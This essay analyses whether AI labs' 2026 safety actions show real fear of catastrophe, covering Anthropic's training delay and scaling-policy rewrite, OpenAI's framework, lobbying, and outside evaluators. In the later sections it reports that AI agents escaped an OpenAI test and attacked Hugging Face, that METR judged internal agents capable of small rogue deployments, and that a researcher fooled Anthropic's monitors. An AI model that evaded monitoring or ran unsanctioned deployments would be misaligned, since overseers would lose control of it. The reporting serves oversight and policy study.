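Anthropic may simply have been short of chips. A company already buying computing at short notice might postpone a huge training run to keep serving customers. A lab can easily be cautious and short of computing at the same time. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for Astra was straining its capacity, just as Altman was discussing a voluntary slowdown with staff.

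Anthropic may instead have delayed the run because it wasn't ready. Large engineering projects often slip, and most outsiders first heard of the November start date when Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved it. A manager whose project is late might find it useful to call the delay a safety measure.

The best evidence against both of these explanations is that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff, including pretraining experts and inference engineers, to other jobs. A company whose training run was late would want its pretraining experts to fix it, and one short of chips would want its inference engineers to get more work out of the chips it had.

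A comfortable lead may have made the delay easier for Anthropic. In February an Anthropic executive had said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A unilateral delay nine months later would make sense if Anthropic no longer thought its competitors were ahead. This is a reason to lower the estimate of what Anthropic gave up, but it doesn't explain why the company used its lead for safety rather than to win customers.

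One of the delay's stated purposes, better protection for model weights, would also appeal to a company with no fear of catastrophe.

Suppose, allowing for all this, that a lab would take measures like Anthropic's with probability 0.2 if its leaders seriously feared a catastrophe, and 0.08 if they didn't (both numbers are invented). The likelihood ratio is 2.5, so an observer who was 30% confident that the leaders had this fear would become about 52% confident. That is much higher than a signature would justify, but lower than the 72% in the earlier example of a costly delay with no obvious excuse.

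### Evidence that would settle it

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Nolan that the summer's pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Verification would also help an observer choose between the explanations, because the company's internal records would differ depending on which one was true.

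| Possible reason for the delay | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity | Anthropic has little new safety work to show by January | It publishes dated results, including embarrassing ones |
| The share offering | Messages from before 19 November about when to announce the delay | Similar delays long after the offering |
| A shortage of chips | The chips reserved for pretraining went to customers | They ran safety experiments or stood idle |
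| An engineering slip | The internal schedule had already moved for technical reasons | Data, code and chips were ready in November |
| A large lead | Anthropic hurries to restart when a rival catches up | It extends the delay after a rival overtakes it |

Most of these records are private, but outsiders will be able to see some of what happens from January onward. If Anthropic later shortens its testing to make up the six weeks, it will have given up very little by delaying.

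An extension would be more informative than the original delay. With a 25% chance of catastrophe and the same assumptions about the downside of delay, another six weeks would be worthwhile if it removed more than about 0.5% of the risk. The downside would grow as rivals caught up, so Anthropic could reasonably stop extending the delay at some point. But if it started training on the first day its promise allowed, with its alignment problems no closer to a solution, its leaders would have to believe that six more weeks of work would achieve almost nothing, that rivals had made waiting too damaging, or that the risk was well below 25%.

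## Safety promises kept, rewritten or lobbied against

Anthropic delayed its next model in November 2026 without having promised to. It had once promised something much stronger, to stop whenever its safety measures fell behind its models, but withdrew that promise in February. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by the time of the delay, Anthropic faced mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally.

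A promise is good evidence of belief only if a company that doubted the danger would hesitate to make it. The promise therefore has to specify what the company will do and what event would trigger it. Outsiders must also be able to check whether that event has occurred and whether the company has responded, and breaking the promise has to do the company serious harm.

A lab that doubts the risk expects to take the cheapest way out of a safety promise, so a promise it can revise is fairly cheap to make, however firm the wording. Suppose a lab promises to stop training if its models become able to help build a biological weapon, and sees a 50% chance of that happening. Stopping would cost it $20 billion, openly breaking the promise would cost $3 billion in lost staff and customers, and rewriting it in advance would cost $200 million in bad publicity (all figures are invented). The promise has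 an expected cost of $10 billion if the lab has to keep it, $1.5 billion if the lab can break it, and $100 million if the lab can rewrite it.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to have matching safeguards in place before going further if a model passed a certain level of dangerous capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said Anthropic had to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with its own safety procedures.

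*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, found that the first version of Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

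Anthropic mostly kept the promise while the burden of doing so was manageable. After the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted to some small lapses, including finishing one set of tests three days late. In May 2025 it could no longer show that its newest model would give a novice little help in making chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on stricter safeguards called ASL-3. These include classifiers that block dangerous questions and sometimes annoy customers by blocking harmless ones. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the later rewriting of the policy at Anthropic, says he believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy like this, because the work needed help from many teams with other priorities.

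Eight days before activating its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the standard's security requirements to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger came from large numbers of users. The argument is reasonable, but a company that couldn't meet its own standard in time would have made the same change.

Anthropic made a major revision to its safety policy on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include the strongest protections, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and reserve the right to lower them if rivals were careless, whereas it now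 starts with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. For the last reason, it cited the research organisation RAND, which says in a report that protecting a model from the most capable governments is "currently not possible". In a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported, Anthropic was blunter and mentioned "heightened competition".

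Karnofsky adds that under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models fell short of them, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. When a company judges for itself whether a promise has been triggered, a harsher penalty for breaking the promise gives it more reason to conclude that it hasn't, which may make its tests less honest.

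Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations, but neither is likely to constrain it much. The first is when it has a significant lead, and it need wait only until it no longer believes it has one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model, or about to have one, can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, so one competitor that can't show this is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If there were five relevant competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting that standard, the chance that all five did would be only 33%.

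Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many people who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Karnofsky replies that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, though he accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy, so it did not break its promise in the narrow sense. But people who joined or defended the company because of the promised pause had good reason to feel misled.

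Smaller changes followed. Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" even where its commitments didn't require it to, but no one could show that it had failed to consider this. In July, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it clarified its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles kept the overall pace steady. Anthropic argues that a steady trend is likely to continue. Even so, a lab could come to depend almost entirely on AI to do its research without reaching the threshold.

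Anthropic has also set itself public goals, which it describes as ambitious but achievable. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met one of them in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system that finds ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. The system had to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic rewards for finding such flaws. Meeting the goal is good evidence that the safety team is competent, but weaker evidence of what the leaders believe, since the company chose a goal it thought it could reach and could have changed it.

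### OpenAI's framework and its clause on rivals

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI said it would not release a model that still posed a "high" risk after safeguards, or continue developing one that still posed a "critical" risk. In April 2025 it added a clause about competitors. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause.

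OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets conditions on using the clause. The company promises to confirm rigorously that the rival has done this, announce any adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The public announcement is valuable because it would let outsiders see OpenAI using the clause. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is much weaker. If safeguards could be scored out of 100 and the careless rival scored 30, OpenAI could go from 80 to 31, provided it judged the added risk to be small. If every lab had such a clause, the others could all end up just above the least careful one.

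A firm threshold would commit OpenAI to the same safeguards whatever its rivals did. That is a greater burden for a lab that doubts the risk, and also for one that believes in it but expects a rival to cause the disaster anyway. By the earlier reasoning about races, a lab that cares only about how much its own models add to the danger will want a clause like this even if it is terrified. The clause is therefore poor evidence of disbelief, though it does show that OpenAI was unwilling to bear the whole burden of caution alone.

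The highest level of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework became relevant in 2026, before OpenAI had finished writing the rules for it. The 2025 version requires safeguards during the development of any model with "Critical" capabilities, but an online commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified them. OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company could not rule out such capabilities in Astra. On 18 August, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, two days before the model went on sale, declared Astra Critical and still linked to the 2025 version.

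The threshold did change what OpenAI did. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company slowed Astra's release and, from 7 August, required monitoring whenever the model used tools. But OpenAI had underestimated the capabilities of the model that attacked Hugging Face, so nobody had been monitoring it. Even a sincere promise tied to a capability threshold fails if the company misjudges the capability.

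Who is left to carry out the promise also matters. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to define the level of risk it considered intolerable. If a company couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

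This promise sounds firmer than anything in the companies' own policies, and it makes no exception for when a rival is careless. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that wanted to continue could decide to tolerate a higher risk. The companies also didn't agree on any penalty for breaking the promise. By Williams and Freund's count, 12 companies had published a framework by early 2026, while the number of signatories had grown to 20.

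The deadline was the easiest part to check, and xAI missed it. The company published only a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, missed that date too, and released Grok 4 before finishing the framework in August. Even a very worried company might refuse to pause development, but it would have little reason not to write a framework, which costs almost nothing compared with training a model. xAI's lateness is therefore better evidence of indifference than a refusal to pause would be.

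### Two attempts to keep score

The promises checked most systematically are an earlier set of eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which 15 companies made in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. They include testing models before release and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed scoring guide to assess what each company had disclosed about the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

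The scores measure how much evidence of compliance companies publish, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security for its weights could get a zero. The scores are still useful, because outsiders can't learn anything from a promise that a company keeps in secret.

For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories. They relied mostly on public documents, but also used a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause at specified danger thresholds, and accused them of "moving the goalposts".

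The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and its reviewers, who included Stuart Russell and David Krueger, largely share its concerns. A panel of sceptics might have given better grades or chosen other indicators. The finding about pauses depends less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new documents.

Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer the survey, which may have lowered their grades. DeepSeek, at least, may not have answered because the Chinese government restricts what it says in public. Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and modify, because the customer then chooses the safety controls.

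### What companies ask of lawmakers

A lab that fears a catastrophe but won't stop alone, like each of the five in the earlier example, has an obvious reason to support laws that would also bind its rivals. So if a lab says it is racing reluctantly, its lobbying is among the best evidence of whether that is true.

The first big test was a 2024 California bill, SB 1047. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and their developers would have had to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should regulate such risks and that the bill would drive talent out of the state. Musk supported it, although it would have applied to xAI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it covered only the largest models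 when smaller ones might be as dangerous.

Anthropic first asked legislators to remove from the bill a proposed state agency and most enforcement that could take place before harm occurred. After they made many of the changes it wanted, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. The critics on the Effective Altruism Forum were therefore right on those two points. *Artificial Guarantees*, a list of broken promises compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, presents that lobbying alongside Amodei's warnings of large-scale destruction within a few years. It doesn't mention that Anthropic ended up mildly in favour of the bill.

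A lab's opposition to one bill is weak evidence that it doesn't fear a catastrophe, because any bill can be badly designed. A worried lab might think that a bill would force it to spend money on useless paperwork, or drive development to a less careful place. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a lab that fears a catastrophe would oppose a bill like SB 1047 with probability 0.4, and a lab that doesn't would oppose it with probability 0.7. An observer who thought there was a 30% chance that the lab feared a catastrophe should lower that to about 20% after seeing it oppose the bill.

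California's next bill, SB 53, addressed many of the objections. It creates no new regulator and mainly requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI did not endorse it, and had asked Newsom to treat companies as complying if they had signed up to European or federal rules. Its concern about duplication is plausible.

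SB 53 makes a published promise slightly more expensive to break. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and a company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic and OpenAI have also written separate documents to meet their legal duties, so either company can rewrite its better-known promises without necessarily changing the ones that California enforces.

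Asking for a rule in general and then rejecting it when it comes closer to being adopted is harder to excuse than opposing a single bill. In May 2023 Altman told senators that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told them that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind about licensing or about the government, but OpenAI had also become much more valuable by then.

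A company can also tell a state that regulation belongs in Washington, then ask Washington to block state laws without putting anything binding in their place. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that companies get relief from state AI laws in return for working voluntarily with the federal government. A few months later, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Andreessen's firm supported the ban, and Amodei publicly opposed it. A company worried about catastrophic risk could reasonably dislike fifty different sets of rules, but it should then want strong national rules.

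Political donations show which of these outcomes people will pay for.

| Who pays | Where the money goes | Amount | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's firm, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and others | Leading the Future | More than $100 million pledged at its launch in August 2025 | One light national framework in place of state rules |
| Meta | Its own political groups | About $65 million by February 2026 | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
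| Anthropic | Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 | Candidates who favour AI safeguards |

One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a law requiring safety plans from frontier developers. Brockman gave his own money, so the donation is evidence about OpenAI's president rather than the company. The donation is somewhat at odds with the essay he and Altman published in November 2026 about keeping people in control. Brockman might reply that American leadership is itself a safety measure and that state laws endanger it.

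Anthropic's $20 million was less than the company took in every three hours that autumn. A company that doubted the danger might spend that much to burden its competitors or to please customers who care about safety. The purpose of the spending is more informative than the amount, because the money went toward electing people who would regulate Anthropic itself.

If a company opposed SB 1047, SB 53 and every federal alternative, and proposed no binding rule of its own, an observer might put the probability of that record at 0.05 if the company feared a catastrophe and 0.3 if it didn't. That would lower the 30% estimate that the company fears a catastrophe to about 7%. Andreessen's firm comes closest to this pattern, and Andreessen says openly that he doesn't believe in the danger.

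### Why companies weaken their promises

A company might weaken a safety promise because it has become less worried, because it has learned that the promise was badly designed, or because keeping it would leave the company too far behind its rivals. Each explanation predicts different accompanying changes.

| Explanation | What an observer would expect to see | What happened at Anthropic in 2026 |
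|---|---|---|
| Less worried | Existing safeguards get weaker and warnings fade | It kept its existing safeguards, and its warnings grew louder |
| Better informed | Some rules get tighter, and the company explains what it learned | It began publishing reports on overall risk that also cover some unreleased models, and described the ambiguous tests |
| Competitive pressure | The most expensive rules go, shortly before they would apply | It dropped the pause when its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years |

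Lower belief in the danger is the weakest explanation for the revision. Karnofsky says he doesn't consider the catastrophic risk from current systems high, but the main reason he gives for the revision is that the old policy had design flaws. Better information explains much of the new design, and competition best explains the timing. Karnofsky says Anthropic could have met the higher requirements in time only by pausing, potentially for years, or by restricting its models so severely that the effect would be similar. He also doubts that such a policy would make any frontier company slow down much unilaterally.

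If he is right, the revision is mainly evidence that the original promise required less sacrifice than it seemed to. To use invented numbers again, a lab that feared a catastrophe might have made the same revision with probability 0.6, and one that didn't with probability 0.8. The revision would then lower an observer's estimate that Anthropic fears a catastrophe only from 30% to 24%. The observer should also reduce the credit they gave Anthropic for its 2023 promise.

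OpenAI's 2025 clause is harder to attribute to better information, because OpenAI pointed to what a rival might do, not to anything it had learned from its tests. Its 2026 rewrite looks more like a response to new information, because it followed an accident. The change OpenAI has described in most detail, compulsory monitoring, also makes its rules stricter and uses computing power.

Amodei now wants Congress to hold everyone to some of these promises. His November essay proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He also hoped to formalise Anthropic's first steps over time. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version of its scaling policy as current. Adding the 14-day wait to the policy would be easy while Anthropic is ahead, so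 keeping it there after a rival had caught up would be more revealing.

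## Accepting outside testing and inspection

A lab that judges for itself whether it has kept its safety promises is under the pressure Karnofsky described, but it can let outsiders do some of the judging. The outsiders may then publish faults the lab wanted to fix quietly, or leak secrets a competitor could use. These risks, rather than the expense, are the main burden of sending this kind of signal.

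### Six kinds of access

The table runs roughly from the access that costs a lab least to the access that costs it most.

| Kind of access | What outsiders can learn | What the lab puts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a survey | Whatever the lab chooses to tell them | An embarrassing answer |
| Tests of a finished model | What any customer could find out | Very little, since the model is already on sale |
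| Tests before release | How a new model behaves while the lab can still fix it | Bad news just before a launch, or a leak about the product |
| An audit | Whether the lab follows its own rules | Proof that it broke a promise |
| Embedded evaluators | How the lab trains and uses its models, and what its staff think | Trade secrets, and incidents that nobody outside knew about |
| A body that can block a release | Whatever it needs to know before it agrees | Control over when the lab can sell its models |

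Even the first kind is too much for some companies. Four of the nine in the July 2026 index left its survey unanswered.

Outsiders can sometimes test a finished model without the lab's consent. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, published tests of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. DeepSeek hadn't agreed to the tests, so they aren't evidence of what its leaders believe.

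Testing before release can still come too late, because labs use new models internally before they sell them. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) made this argument in January 2025, according to its *Updates*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 escaped from a test inside OpenAI, and a check timed to a product launch might have missed them.

Amodei wants embedded evaluators with employee-like access to verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models.

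No frontier lab has volunteered for the last kind. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict a general-purpose model's availability on the European market or withdraw it, but labs must accept that power to do business in Europe, whatever they think of the danger.

### What the labs have let outsiders do

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading labs agreed that governments should be able to test their models before release. The following April, Politico reported that most of them had not yet given Britain's new AI Safety Institute pre-release access. Britain has since renamed it the AI Security Institute, and its American counterpart is now called CAISI.

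| Lab | Access for METR | Access for the government institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three weeks testing its internal monitoring (published March 2026), a pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), a team with employee-like access | An agreement with the American institute in August 2024, and a joint British and American test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn |
| OpenAI | A pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026), three weeks testing its internal monitoring (October 2026) | The same kind of agreement in August 2024, and a joint test of its o1 model before release that year |
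| Google | Its most capable internal models, for a report in May 2026 | Early access to Gemini 3 for the British institute in November 2025 |
| Meta | Its most capable internal models, for the same report | It took part in the 2023 agreement |

The two joint government tests were limited in time and gave neither institute power over the release. METR's three weeks at Anthropic covered only some of the company's monitoring and security systems. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, each sent one employee to OpenAI. METR lists these four companies and Amazon as past partners in assessing risk, but not xAI.

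For its *Progress Report* (May 2026), METR went beyond testing one model and studied the best internal models at four companies, along with private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It thought the agents couldn't yet hide a large one from an active investigation. METR had to rely on the companies' own statements for part of its evidence.

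A METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitors by playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught this almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, so METR thought a current model would find it very hard to do the same.

Anthropic and OpenAI gained from these visits because skilled people found weaknesses in their defences. CAISI also found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent in 2025, and OpenAI fixed them within a working day. Even a company that did not fear human extinction would welcome that kind of help.

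A lab's response to a warning is better evidence of what it believes than its willingness to be inspected. METR published its report on rogue deployments two months before the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI still wasn't monitoring the model responsible. OpenAI's leaders had misjudged the model, so they may not have dismissed the warning. Still, a lab can clearly admit inspectors without becoming much more careful.

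### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to embed evaluators, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. For Anthropic, that averages at least $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its sales at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic also admits that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) covers AEF-1, an earlier standard for the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations in general.

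On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving METR employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, as another evaluator and says the company has begun talks with several more, including Hugging Face.

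Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with effort equal to about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on computing, staffing and the use of AI. The work began a month before Amodei's public promise, which makes it less likely that Anthropic let METR in only to support the essay.

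The terms changed during the autumn. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing. Under the newer terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can still require redactions.

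For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Jurkovic and colleagues had read only a risk report for the earlier review, while METR's embedded team saw far more that a competitor would want, so the redactions probably don't mean that Anthropic had become more secretive.

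The access revealed things Anthropic had not told the public. In August the company had said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it would have left readers more confident than Anthropic was.

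METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had asked METR back after the May criticism, so it probably wanted more than praise.

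### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the Trump administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Pichai for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

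1. Technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed that by 31 December it will form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have their board committees meet by the same date. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

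The accord creates no new legal duties, so the government can't use it to enforce any of this. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that on the day of the signing the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. Under ordinary law, a listed company could still be sued for falsely telling investors it had hired an auditor, but probably not for hiring a weak auditor and giving it little to look at.

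A signature on the accord is almost no evidence that the signer believes in the danger. Both Amodei and his critic Huang signed. Anthropic had announced its arrangement with Accenture 11 days earlier, so the promise to hire an outside evaluator required nothing more of it. But refusing an invitation from the president could have hurt any of the signers.

The choices that follow will be more informative. A worried company would choose an auditor with a record of finding faults, let it decide what to examine, and let it publish its findings. By February outsiders should be able to see which auditor each company hired, and perhaps on what terms.

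### Are the evaluators independent?

METR is funded by donors. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier labs. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Its funders include Britain's AI Security Institute, so those two evaluators aren't entirely independent of each other. The labs also give METR extensive free access to their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as testing.

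*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. Gyges points out that some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR discloses, and that METR works from a shared research centre that also hosts some lab staff. The rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify people with such ties. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Mills found a wider lack of trust in safety evaluators, partly because they and the industry share a pool of funders.

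The ties are real, but METR's published disagreements with Anthropic count against the idea that it protects its friends. Friendship could still affect which questions it asks, and readers can't see what it left out. The objection that evaluators lack authority is stronger. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority. Even that may not be enough. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor, reviewed the Federal Reserve Bank of New York at its own request and found its supervisors too deferential to the banks.

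Accenture has a more familiar conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays it. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also admits pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture earns about $70 billion a year, so it could afford to lose Anthropic as a client. But it also makes money by helping companies adopt AI, and a frightening report about a leading model would hurt that business.

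There is good evidence from another industry that it matters who pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where each factory normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of the measurements. False reports that a factory met the pollution standard fell by 80%, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure than a model's intentions, so a biased evaluator of AI would be harder to catch.

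Publishing evidence is another protection. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outsiders need to see the evidence behind a verdict to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. She adds that companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify, so evaluators should concentrate on producing new evidence. By her standard, Anthropic's redactions are a serious loss, whatever the reason for them.

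### Why a doubter might say yes

A lab that is sure its models are harmless has little to fear from a test. Suppose a damaging public finding would cost a lab $5 billion in sales (these figures are invented). A lab that sees a 5% chance of such a finding expects to lose $250 million by letting evaluators in, while one that sees a 40% chance expects to lose $2 billion. This reverses Spence's job-market example, because a lab that sincerely believes its models are dangerous pays more to send the signal.

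The believer also gains more from outside testing, because it expects the evaluators to catch something that might otherwise lead to disaster. If it thinks their work would lower its risk of a $1 trillion loss by half a percentage point, that work is worth $5 billion to it. A doubter might value the same work at almost nothing, but would still accept testing if the good publicity were worth more than $250 million.

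A company may also accept inspection because it hopes the law will force it on others. In September, Amodei called on governments to make other frontier companies match Anthropic's step, and in November he proposed a law that would force inspection on them. A company that has already paid for evaluators loses nothing when its rivals must do the same, and a small rival would be less able to afford it. The request is consistent with seeking an advantage, but a company that was racing reluctantly would also want such a law.

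### Why a believer might say no

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman studied a similar problem between states in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). Each side of an arms agreement needs enough inspection to be sure the other isn't cheating. But the same inspection may show an enemy where to attack or how to catch up. If any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating would also expose too much, the two sides won't agree, even though both would prefer fewer weapons on both sides.

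AI data centres could easily create this problem. Inspectors checking whether a state is secretly training a forbidden model might have to learn where its chips are, how many it has and what they are computing. Its army or intelligence services may be using the same chips. In an invented example, a treaty that limits training is worth 10 units to a state, and the other side will sign only if inspectors have at least an 80% chance of catching a secret training run.

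| What inspectors may do | Chance of catching a secret run | Host's loss from exposed secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Measure power use from outside | 30% | 1 |
| Count the chips inside | 60% | 4 |
| Read records of what the chips computed | 90% | 12 |

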